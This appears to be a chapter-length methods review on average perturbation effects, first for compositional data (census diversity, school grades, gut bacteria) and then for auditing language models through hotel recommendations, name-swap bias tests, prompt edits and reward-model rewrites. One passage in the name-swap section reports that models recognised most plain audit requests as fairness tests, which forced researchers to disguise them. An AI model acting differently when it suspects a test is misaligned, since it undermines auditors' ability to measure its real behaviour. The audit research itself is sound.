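Moving towards equal shares is a directional perturbation. Moving a tenth of the way from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ gives about $(0.483, 0.303, 0.213)$. The effect is the path average $\tau$ defined above, where $f$ is differentiated only along directions that keep the sum of the shares at one. If $f(z) = 30z_2$, this move raises the outcome by 0.1, while removing the first part raises it by 9, from 9 to 18.

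Queries give both kinds of effect for a fitted model, but for the regression function the effects have to come from data.

### One variable to move and the rest to hold fixed

Lundborg and Pfister use a change of variables to turn this into an ordinary estimation problem. They rewrite each composition as a pair $(L, W)$, where $L$ is a single number that changes along the path and $W$ contains everything that stays the same. The pair determines the composition, so this loses no information.

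For moves towards equal shares, $L$ can be a diversity index based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Subtracting that coefficient from 1 gives

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j<k}|z_j - z_k|,$$

where $d$ is the number of parts and the sum runs over every pair of parts. The index equals 1 when all shares are equal and $1/d$ when one part makes up the whole. $W$ is then the direction from the composition to equal shares, scaled so that its absolute values add up to one. The table shows the pair for three changes to $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$.

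| Change | New composition | $L$ before and after | $W$, which stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first part and rescale | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0, 1 | The composition after removal, (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Move a tenth of the way to equal shares | (0.483, 0.303, 0.213) | 0.80, 0.82 | The direction, (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| Multiply the first part by 1.1 and rescale | (0.524, 0.286, 0.190) | 0, 0.095 | The mix of the other parts, 0.6 to 0.4 |

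In the last row, $L$ is the log-odds of the first share, $\log(z_1/(1-z_1))$.

The change of variables must meet one condition. Raising $L$ by a small amount with $W$ fixed must move the composition exactly as raising $\gamma$ by that amount does. The directional effect is then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial \ell}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid L=\ell, W]\Big|_{\ell = L}\right],$$

an average partial effect of $L$ with $W$ as the other features, so the doubly robust formula of the section on bias correction applies. For a binary perturbation, $L$ is 1 for cases already at the endpoint and 0 for the rest, and

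$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid L=1, W] - Y\,\big]}{\mathbb{P}(L=0)}.$$

This compares people who have a species with people who lack it but have the same mix of other species, so the data must contain both groups.

Some paths have no suitable $L$. The number of species present is a natural measure of diversity, but it changes in jumps, so it cannot serve as $L$.

Researchers can estimate the effect of $L$ without assuming a formula or use the partially linear regression from earlier sections. In Lundborg and Pfister's simulations, with 250 to 4,000 cases, the partially linear intervals worked well when $L$ had the same effect everywhere but could fail when it didn't. The estimator that assumes no formula worked in both situations but was less reliable in small samples.

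In a simulation, adjusting for $W$ corrects the sign of an estimated effect. The probability of a disease is 0.75 when two microbes are both present. It rises by 0.125 if the first is absent and falls by 0.5 if the second is absent. The second is absent half the time when the first is absent, and is always present otherwise. Comparing people with and without the first microbe therefore gives $0.125 - 0.5\times0.5 = -0.125$, which has the wrong sign. With 1,000 cases, this comparison gave an estimate of −0.12, while the estimated removal effect, which adjusts for $W$, was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.21.

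### Diversity and pay in census data

Many researchers study diversity by regressing an outcome on a diversity index. But groups with the same index can have different racial make-ups, and the make-up may also be related to the outcome.

Lundborg and Pfister tested this on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They sorted people into 978 artificial communities of about 50, and the outcome was the proportion of each community earning over \$50,000. Most communities were random. In one version of the data, 92 were about as diverse as the population but less educated, and 75 were more diverse and better educated, which was meant to build in a positive effect of diversity. A second version used pay instead of education. The table gives the change in the outcome per unit of the diversity index, with 95 per cent intervals.

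| Method | Communities built on education | Communities built on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the index | −0.082 (−0.144 to −0.019) | −0.120 (−0.194 to −0.046) |
| Regression on the index, adjusted for racial shares | −0.232 (−1.246 to 0.781) | −0.662 (−1.892 to 0.568) |
| Move towards equal shares | 0.233 (0.060 to 0.406) | 0.614 (0.429 to 0.799) |
| Move towards equal shares, adjusted for age, sex and education | 0.074 (−0.046 to 0.194) | 0.611 (0.455 to 0.768) |

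The ordinary regression finds a significant negative effect. Adjusting it for the racial shares does not help, because the shares determine the index exactly, which leaves almost nothing to estimate from. The perturbation effect is positive. In the first version, a 0.1 increase in the index goes with 2.3 percentage points more high earners, whereas the regression estimates 0.8 points fewer. Adjusting for education removes most of the effect in that version, as it should, because the effect operates through education.

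The design fixes only the sign of the effect, which the researchers built into 167 communities. In another simulation, the true effect is exactly 1. The ordinary regression estimate was −1.57, and the perturbation estimate was 0.63, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.12. The interval contains the true value, but the perturbation estimate is more than a third too low.

### Diversity and grades in New York schools

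The real data cover 1,217 New York schools and include average grades in English and maths and the percentages of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White pupils. Background variables include economic need, attendance and the percentage of pupils learning English. The table gives the change in average grade per unit of the diversity index.

| Method | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the index | 1.079 (0.934 to 1.223) | 1.231 (1.040 to 1.422) |
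| Regression on the index, adjusted for background | 0.300 (0.192 to 0.408) | 0.354 (0.212 to 0.497) |
| Move towards equal shares | 0.348 (0.108 to 0.589) | 0.101 (−0.171 to 0.373) |
| Move towards equal shares, adjusted for background | 0.161 (0.002 to 0.320) | 0.042 (−0.171 to 0.255) |

Without background variables, the regression associates an increase of 0.1 in the index with 0.108 more grade points in English, but the same increase along the path towards equal shares goes with only 0.035 more. In maths the path effect is indistinguishable from zero. Lundborg and Pfister conclude that differences in racial make-up account for much of the regression's result. The unadjusted figures support this strongly. After adjustment the evidence is weaker for English, because the interval for the path effect includes the regression's estimate of 0.300.

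These figures are not necessarily causal effects. The path effect is causal if nothing unrecorded influences both a school's composition and its grades, which is doubtful when parents choose schools. Even then, it is the effect of changing the whole composition, since no intervention can change "diversity" alone.

### Which way is more diverse

Ailer and colleagues object to the idea of an effect of diversity, because there are infinitely many ways to raise a diversity index by a given amount. Diversity indices are also inconsistent with one another. The Shannon index changes along a curve of compositions with the same Simpson index, so one index would appear to have no effect where the other has one.

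The example $f(z) = 30z_2$ shows how much the direction matters. All the moves below start from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and raise the index.

| Move | Change in the outcome per unit of the index |
|---|---|
| Straight towards equal shares | 5 |
| Towards equal shares, with all log-ratios shrinking in proportion | 8.3 |
| From the first part to the second | 45 |
| From the first part to the third | 0 |
| From the second part to the third | −45 |

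A perturbation meets the objection by specifying the path along which the features change, but the resulting effect applies only to that path. The first two rows show two reasonable ways to move "towards equal shares". Lundborg and Pfister use the straight path, while the other comes from the older approach of analysing the logarithms of ratios between parts. A school district that knows which pupils a new policy would bring in should instead use the direction in which those pupils would shift the shares.

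The same choice arises for a single part. Suppose someone spends 8 hours a day sleeping, 8 working, 5 watching television, 1 on sport and 2 on everything else. If the share of sport rises and the other shares shrink in proportion, an extra hour of sport takes 21 minutes from sleep, 21 from work, 13 from television and 5 from everything else. To find out whether people would be happier with more sport and less television, a researcher should move time only between those two. The framework allows this by letting the researcher specify which parts shrink and which grow.

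### Gut bacteria and body mass index

The measured effect depends on the speed of the change as well as its direction. When one part grows and the others shrink in proportion, the path can run at unit speed, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all the shares. One unit is then an increase of 0.5 in the part's share, because the other parts lose as much as it gains. The path can also run at multiplicative speed, which Huang and colleagues had used earlier for fitted models. This is the rate at which the shares change when the part's absolute amount grows by a percentage. It suits sequencing data because the effect on the shares of a 10 per cent increase in one species doesn't depend on the unknown total, whereas the effect of adding a million bacteria does.

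At multiplicative speed, the measure also generalises the coefficients of the log-contrast model, the standard regression for compositions:

$$f(z) = \sum_j \beta_j \log z_j, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 0.$$

Multiplying part $j$ by $c$ and rescaling adds $\beta_j\log c$ to the prediction. The rescaling itself doesn't change the prediction, because it subtracts the same number from every logarithm and the coefficients sum to zero. The rate of change at $c = 1$ is therefore $\beta_j$.

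Lundborg and Pfister compared the measures on 4,581 US participants in American Gut, a volunteer project that sequences gut bacteria. The outcome was body mass index (BMI) and the features were the shares of 561 species. They estimated the perturbation effects using partially linear regression with random forests. The table gives the typical size of the estimates and the number of species that stayed significant after a correction for multiple testing.

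| Measure | Median absolute estimate, in BMI points | Unit | Significant species |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the species, unit speed | 10.6 | An increase of 0.5 in its share | 9 |
| More of the species, multiplicative speed | 0.022 | One unit of log-odds | 5 |
| Removal of the species | 0.13 | The whole change from present to absent | 2 |
| Log-contrast regression | 0.025 | One unit of log-odds | 2 |

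The first figure looks large because it describes an increase of 0.5 in a species' share, which is more than anyone's gut changes. That increase is about 220 times the standard deviation of a typical species' share, so the estimate amounts to roughly 0.05 BMI points per standard deviation. The two speeds also weight people differently. A person with a 0.1 per cent share of a species moves about 500 times as slowly at multiplicative speed as at unit speed. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.55.

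The log-contrast coefficients should agree best with the multiplicative effects, since both describe gradual increases on the same scale. Instead, their rank correlation with the removal effects was −0.79, while their correlations with the two gradual effects were 0.37 and 0.32. (The negative sign is expected, because removal is the opposite of an increase.)

The likely cause is how the log-contrast model deals with zeros. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts add a small constant, a pseudocount, to every share. With a pseudocount of 0.00001, an increase from zero to a share of 0.1 per cent raises the logarithm by 4.6, while doubling that share raises it by only 0.69. The regression then mostly measures whether a species is present. With a pseudocount a hundred times smaller, the increase from zero would raise the logarithm by 9.2, and the estimated influence of many species varied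 strongly with the pseudocount. Ailer and colleagues add a constant to the counts and cite research that supports this, and Huang and colleagues choose the constant based on prediction error. Neither approach separates the effect of having a species from the effect of having more of it.

Perturbations can separate the effect of a species' presence from that of its abundance, because they don't require taking the logarithm of zero. The removal effect describes presence and absence. People without the species contribute nothing to the effect at multiplicative speed, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. If the slope averages 0.1 among the 20 per cent of people who carry a species, the effect over everyone is 0.02. The effect at unit speed also includes introducing the species into the guts of people who lack it. The species most significant for removal overlapped little with those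 most significant at unit speed.

Importance scores that ignore the constraint did worse. Lundborg and Pfister computed permutation importance with a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, and the species rankings differed between models. Shuffling one share creates lists that no longer add up to one, so the scores depend on how each model extrapolates. A score that measures how much accuracy a share adds to the others was also inconsistent. Each share can be calculated from the others, so the true score is zero for every species and the estimates were noise. The perturbation effects from partially linear regression were consistent across the three models. The more flexible estimate of the removal effect was less stable, perhaps because it divides by an estimated probability.

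They also ran partially linear regression on each share directly, with the other shares as controls, as if one share could change while the others stayed fixed. The effect of each species then appeared to explain more than $10^{16}$ times the total variance of BMI. Because the shares sum to one, controlling for the others leaves only rounding and fitting errors in the share of interest, and the method divides by the tiny variance of those errors. With the change of variables, the same calculation gave between a billionth and a tenth of the variance for every species.

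## Average effects of edits to a language model's input, from 2024

Editing one feature of a text often changes others, much as one share of a composition can rise only if others fall. Making a complaint politer, for example, usually makes it longer. Text also has no derivative with respect to tone or an applicant's name, because every edit is a jump to a new text, like removing a species from a gut sample. And a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers.

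Random outputs add noise but not bias. Turn each output into a number, such as a rating, or 1 for "recommended" and 0 for "not recommended". Let $\hat f(x)$ be the average of that number over repeated runs on the prompt $x$. If $e$ is the edit, its average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(e(X)) - \hat f(X)\big],$$

and a single run on each version of each prompt is enough to estimate it without bias. Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with variance $B$, and randomness adds variance $W$ to the difference between one pair of runs. With $N$ pairs in total and $r$ pairs per prompt, the variance of the estimated average is $(rB + W)/N$. This is smallest at $r = 1$, so extra queries should go to new prompts and not to repeats.

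### Assigning attributes at random

Auditors can avoid the side effects of editing by building the text from a template. A hotel listing might have separate lines for price, guest rating and number of reviews, and a computer fills each line at random. Survey researchers show people similar random profiles, such as those of political candidates or job applicants, in conjoint experiments. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the usual summary of the results, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

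Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as follows. Let $\bar Y(a)$ be the average outcome for a profile with attributes $a$, for example the probability that a respondent chooses it over randomly drawn competitors. The AMCE of moving attribute $j$ from a reference level $\ell_0$ to the level $\ell$ is

$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}_{A_{-j}\sim\pi}\big[\bar Y(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar Y(\ell_0, A_{-j})\big],$$

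where $\pi$ is the distribution of the other attributes. This is the first section's average for a yes/no feature, except that the researcher has chosen the distribution.

If a computer assigns the guest rating independently of everything else, hotels with high and low ratings have the same mix of prices and reviews on average, so the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the AMCE. The auditor needs no fitted regression or score function, because the auditor set the probability of each level. Ordinary least squares on indicators for the levels estimates the same effects, even if the attributes interact. Every query also helps estimate the effect of every attribute, whereas forward differences take an extra query for each feature.

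A drawback of the AMCE is that it depends on $\pi$. Suppose a top rating raises a hotel's chance of recommendation by 40 percentage points if it has thousands of reviews, and by 20 points if it has few. If half of the listings have thousands of reviews, the AMCE is 30 points, but if nine in ten do, it is 38. The AMCE may also miss interactions, as *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) points out. Opposite effects cancel out, as they do in the earlier averages.

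Auditors who pay for each query may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals raises the false positive rate, so Molitor and colleagues derive intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. In common conjoint settings, their stopping rules often reduced the sample size by more than a quarter.

### Which hotel a model recommends

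Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used this design on twelve models, from small open-weight systems to Claude Fable 5. Each request described a traveller and five invented hotels, and the model had to recommend one hotel. The researchers randomised seven attributes and the order of the hotels. They collected 3,024 choices per model in the main experiment and made over 60,000 calls in total. Two of the three researchers work for a hospitality company, which provided the computing resources, but the team fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

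| Change to a hotel's listing | Change in the chance of recommendation, percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | 31.6 | 30.9 to 32.4 |
| Guest rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| Eco-certification | 11.6 | 11.0 to 12.2 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | 8.3 | 7.6 to 9.1 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
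| Management replies to reviews | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 | −2.4 to −1.2 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −3.7 | −4.7 to −2.7 |
| \$249 a night instead of \$129 | −30.0 | −30.8 to −29.3 |

The model picks one hotel out of five, so the average chance of being picked is 20 per cent. The AMCEs therefore imply chances of about 6, 16 and 38 per cent for hotels rated 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7. Raising a rating from 4.3 to 4.7 increases the chance about twice as much as raising it from 3.9 to 4.3, so a single effect per rating point would describe neither step well.

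The same problem affects converting effects into money. Baig and colleagues divide each effect by the average effect of price, which is 30.0 points over \$120, or 0.25 points per dollar. This makes first place in the list worth about \$12 a night compared with the other places. But the first \$60 above \$129 lowers the chance by 21.4 points, and the next \$60 lowers it by 8.7. If first place helps cheap and expensive hotels equally, it is worth about \$8 a night to a cheap one and \$20 to an expensive one.

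Averaging over models hides more variation than averaging over listings does. The effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. List order had almost no effect on most models' choices, but being listed first added about 26 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The intervals in the table are narrow because the number of choices is large, and they don't include this variation between models. For a hotel manager whose guests all use one assistant, the estimate for that assistant is more useful than the average.

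The results barely depended on how the researchers phrased the request. Across nine phrasings, the standard deviation of each effect was at most 1.5 points. Presenting the listings as web search results changed no effect by more than 1.3 points. The description of the traveller mattered more. Eco-certification offset an extra \$65 a night for a couple who cared about sustainability and \$37 for a family on a budget. At most 0.7 per cent of the reasons the models gave for their choices mentioned list order, so asking a model for its reasons would not have revealed the effect of list order.

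### Swapping names on applications

Studies that swap names on otherwise identical applications disagree about whether language models favour or penalise minority applicants. Martin Lukk's 2026 benchmark on charitable aid suggested that the evaluation format could be a cause, because the same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

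They combined each of 12 applications per field with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with open weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). The models rated one application from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision about it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. The 36 main comparisons covered three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None was significant after a correction for multiple testing.

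In hiring, Black names raised the rating by 0.047 points compared with White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the 0.090 points in the aid benchmark. The models shortlisted 56 per cent of applications, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points. In rankings, the difference was 0.008 positions (interval −0.044 to 0.060) after the researchers added 12,000 more ranked applications.

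To test whether their study could detect an effect if one existed, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 positions at 0.48. For an added disparity of 0.10, their estimate was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking difference above 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the largest difference in the aid benchmark, 0.067. For lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of the benchmark's size.

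They also tried making the request through a function call, as software agents do, and rewording the instructions, but detected no effect from either. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results reflect the audit's design more than demographic bias, but the interval for the difference between the list-order effect and the largest demographic effect includes zero. The data support the weaker claim that both effects are small and that the effect of list order may be larger.

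The test of rewording shows how a difference in averages can be biased. Under one new wording, applications with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. But the assignment schedule had accidentally given Black names the weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, and the ones given White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers gave every application an equal number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. The difference in averages is unbiased only if the name is independent of everything else in the application.

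Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. The models always gave equal ranks to four applications that differed only in the names. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence about race. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, the models described 89 per cent of them as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised their main rankings by mixing applications of different quality, and the models described only 2 per cent of those as fairness tests. When the question instead listed "a test of fairness" among several answers, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised rankings. They also chose it for 74 per cent of requests that contained no demographic contrast, which suggests that the multiple-choice question prompted the answer.

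The audit allowed ties, whereas earlier side-by-side audits forced the models to rank identical applications. Forced ranking may explain part of the reversal in the aid benchmark.

### Adding one word to a question

A completely controlled edit can affect a model's answers when it should not. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one irrelevant word to the end of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and measured whether the model answered correctly. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting to one of three degrees. In the main experiment, seven models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word). In a second experiment, they could answer freely.

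The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no added word and with a random word added. Cohen's $d$ is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across questions. Multiplying $d$ by 30, the square root of the number of questions (900), gives the $t$-statistic.

| Model | Single token: no word, random word | $d$ | Free answer: no word, random word | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
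| GPT-5-nano | 64.7, 60.3 | −0.18 | 76.2, 74.6 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1, 45.9 | −0.36 | 79.4, 77.7 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4, 15.7 | −0.26 | 13.3, 11.1 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0, 19.5 | −0.20 | 30.8, 30.4 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9, 30.4 | −0.11 | 38.2, 34.3 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7, 25.1 | −0.12 | 39.1, 38.3 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1, 10.0 | −0.05 | 18.0, 17.8 | 0.00 |

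Editing the question made a significant difference in 24 of the 35 combinations of model and type of word when answers were limited to a single token, but in only 4 when the models could answer freely. Most of the effect therefore comes from combining an odd word with a very restrictive answer format, which few users would impose.

Shimgekar and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls as insults become stronger, which happened in four of the seven models. But with single-token answers, a random word reduced accuracy more than the strongest insults did in six of the seven models. How unexpected the added words are seems to matter at least as much as how rude they are.

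The average also depends on the mix of questions and on where the word goes. A random word lowered Gemini's accuracy by 29 points on arithmetic and 2 points on elementary science, so the overall loss of 13 points is not close to either. The strongest insults cut Gemini's accuracy by 21 per cent of its original value when placed at the end of the question, 7 per cent at the start and 2 per cent in the middle.

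### Rewriting a text twice

Templates and single words do not work for attributes such as helpfulness or sentiment, which run through a whole text. Such attributes matter for reward models, which score answers. Developers use these scores to train language models, so they need to know which attributes affect them. A naive estimate compares the average scores of existing answers labelled as, say, long or short. This is the same difference in averages as before, but nobody has randomised the length, so if long answers also tend to contain fewer mistakes, the difference includes the effect of the mistakes.

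*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, instead uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, with instructions to change only the chosen attribute. GPT-4o also makes changes it wasn't asked to make, such as correcting typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the effect of the attribute plus the effect of the corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back to the original attribute, and to compare the two rewritten texts. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. The estimated effect for one answer is

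$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,}\\[2pt] R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it lacks it,}\end{cases}$$

and RATE is the average of $\delta$ over all answers. Averaging only over answers that lack the attribute gives the effect of adding it, which is the kind of average that Löwe and colleagues prefer. Averaging over answers that have it gives the effect of having it instead of losing it. The two can differ substantially.

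One film review in the test starts with a vowel, is full of typos and has a reward of −7.6. Its rewrite starts with a consonant, has no typos and has a reward of −5.6, so comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, still has no typos and also has a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives a $\delta$ of 0.

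Two assumptions make the average unbiased. First, the unwanted changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative. Second, the reward must be a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and everything that rewriting leaves alone, and one for the features that rewriting may change. Write these parts as $g(w,z)$ and $h(\xi)$ for a given prompt, where $z$ is what stays the same and $\xi$ is what may change. The expected value of $\delta$ is then

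$$g(1,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(\xi)] - g(0,z) - \mathbb{E}[h(\xi)] = g(1,z) - g(0,z).$$

If only the second assumption fails, $\delta$ still estimates an average effect, but for text in the rewriter's style. For example, if a reward model penalises negative sentiment more in tidy prose than in messy prose, and the rewriter produces tidy prose, $\delta$ estimates the larger penalty. If the first assumption fails, for example because the rewriter adds detail whenever it makes an answer more positive, $\delta$ also includes the effect of the extra detail.

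Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they could predict the answer. In the first test, they measured how starting with a vowel affects a review's reward. It should have no effect, but they added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative, while RATE stayed close to zero. In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier and made length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment in the data. The naive estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE stayed near zero.

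The true effects are unknown for leading reward models, but the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. This is plausible, but it depends on rewrites that change length and little else, which is hard because a longer answer normally contains more information. The researchers judge the quality of rewrites by reading them. Some attributes do not fit every text; after two rewrites for sentiment, for example, a neutral question about folding clothes mentioned clothes that were "frustratingly square".

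The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about \$60.

### Comparing whole answers

A reward or a rating is a number, but many outputs are free text, such as medical advice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether an edit changes the distribution of such answers at all. The procedure has four steps:

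1. Draw $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ answers to the edited one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Compute the similarity of each pair of original answers, and of each original answer with each answer to the edited prompt.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
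4. Shuffle the $2k$ answers into two random groups and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one, counting the real one as an extra shuffle.

The shuffles reuse the same answers, so they need no further queries. A small p-value is evidence that the meaning of the answers has shifted, but a large one does not rule out an effect, because the test detects only differences that the embedding captures, and the results were sensitive to the choice of embedding. Like the mean squared slope in the section on importance scores, the divergence shows that something changed but not in which direction.

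In the main demonstration, the researchers asked a healthcare question and added an instruction to act as a certain character. The answers should have stayed the same for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, and changed for four other roles, such as comedian and child. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the 8 tests on medical roles found a significant change, and 5 of the 8 on other roles did. For seven smaller models, significant changes were about as common for medical roles (7 of 28 tests) as for other roles (6 of 28).

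The size of the divergence is hard to interpret. For GPT-4 it was 0.22 for the doctor, which was not a detectable change, and 0.32 for the comedian, which was highly significant. Random variation between answers can apparently produce a value of about 0.2 by itself, so the divergence should be compared with its value under shuffling. When an auditor can define a meaningful measure in advance, such as whether the advice includes seeing a doctor, the average effect on that measure is easier to use. The test is more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to measure.

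### Other versions, prompts and decisions

An audit can establish how a particular version of a model responds to an attribute under a particular prompt. Two examples are the 26-point advantage of first place in Gemini 2.0 Flash and the absence of a large name effect on hiring in the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. The confidence intervals for these results don't apply to later versions of the models. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study of résumé screening in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Baig and colleagues recorded the exact version of each model so that later audits could measure such changes.

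More queries do not make an audit representative of other prompts. The 40,726 requests use only 12 applications per field and ten names per racial group, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat unusual applications, or race conveyed through dialect or photographs. The aid benchmark illustrates the problem. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran its original materials on their five models, both of its effects reappeared in the same direction, though with intervals that included zero, so the materials may have mattered more than the format.

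These audits leave out some steps of real decisions. A travel assistant first searches for hotels, but Baig and colleagues studied only its choice among five it already had. Half of the hotels in their listings had an eco-certificate, and price was unrelated to rating. Real hotels with higher ratings probably charge more, and the rating mattered more for hotels with many reviews, so the average effect of a better rating would be different in a real city. For reward models, the effect of an attribute on the reward does not show how a language model trained on those rewards will behave.

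An auditor with access to a company's actual prompt and a sample of real applications could remove some of these gaps by editing the names on those applications and averaging the effects. The average would then apply to the inputs the system really receives. It would still not show who gets the job, because a recruiter may disagree with the model's rating.
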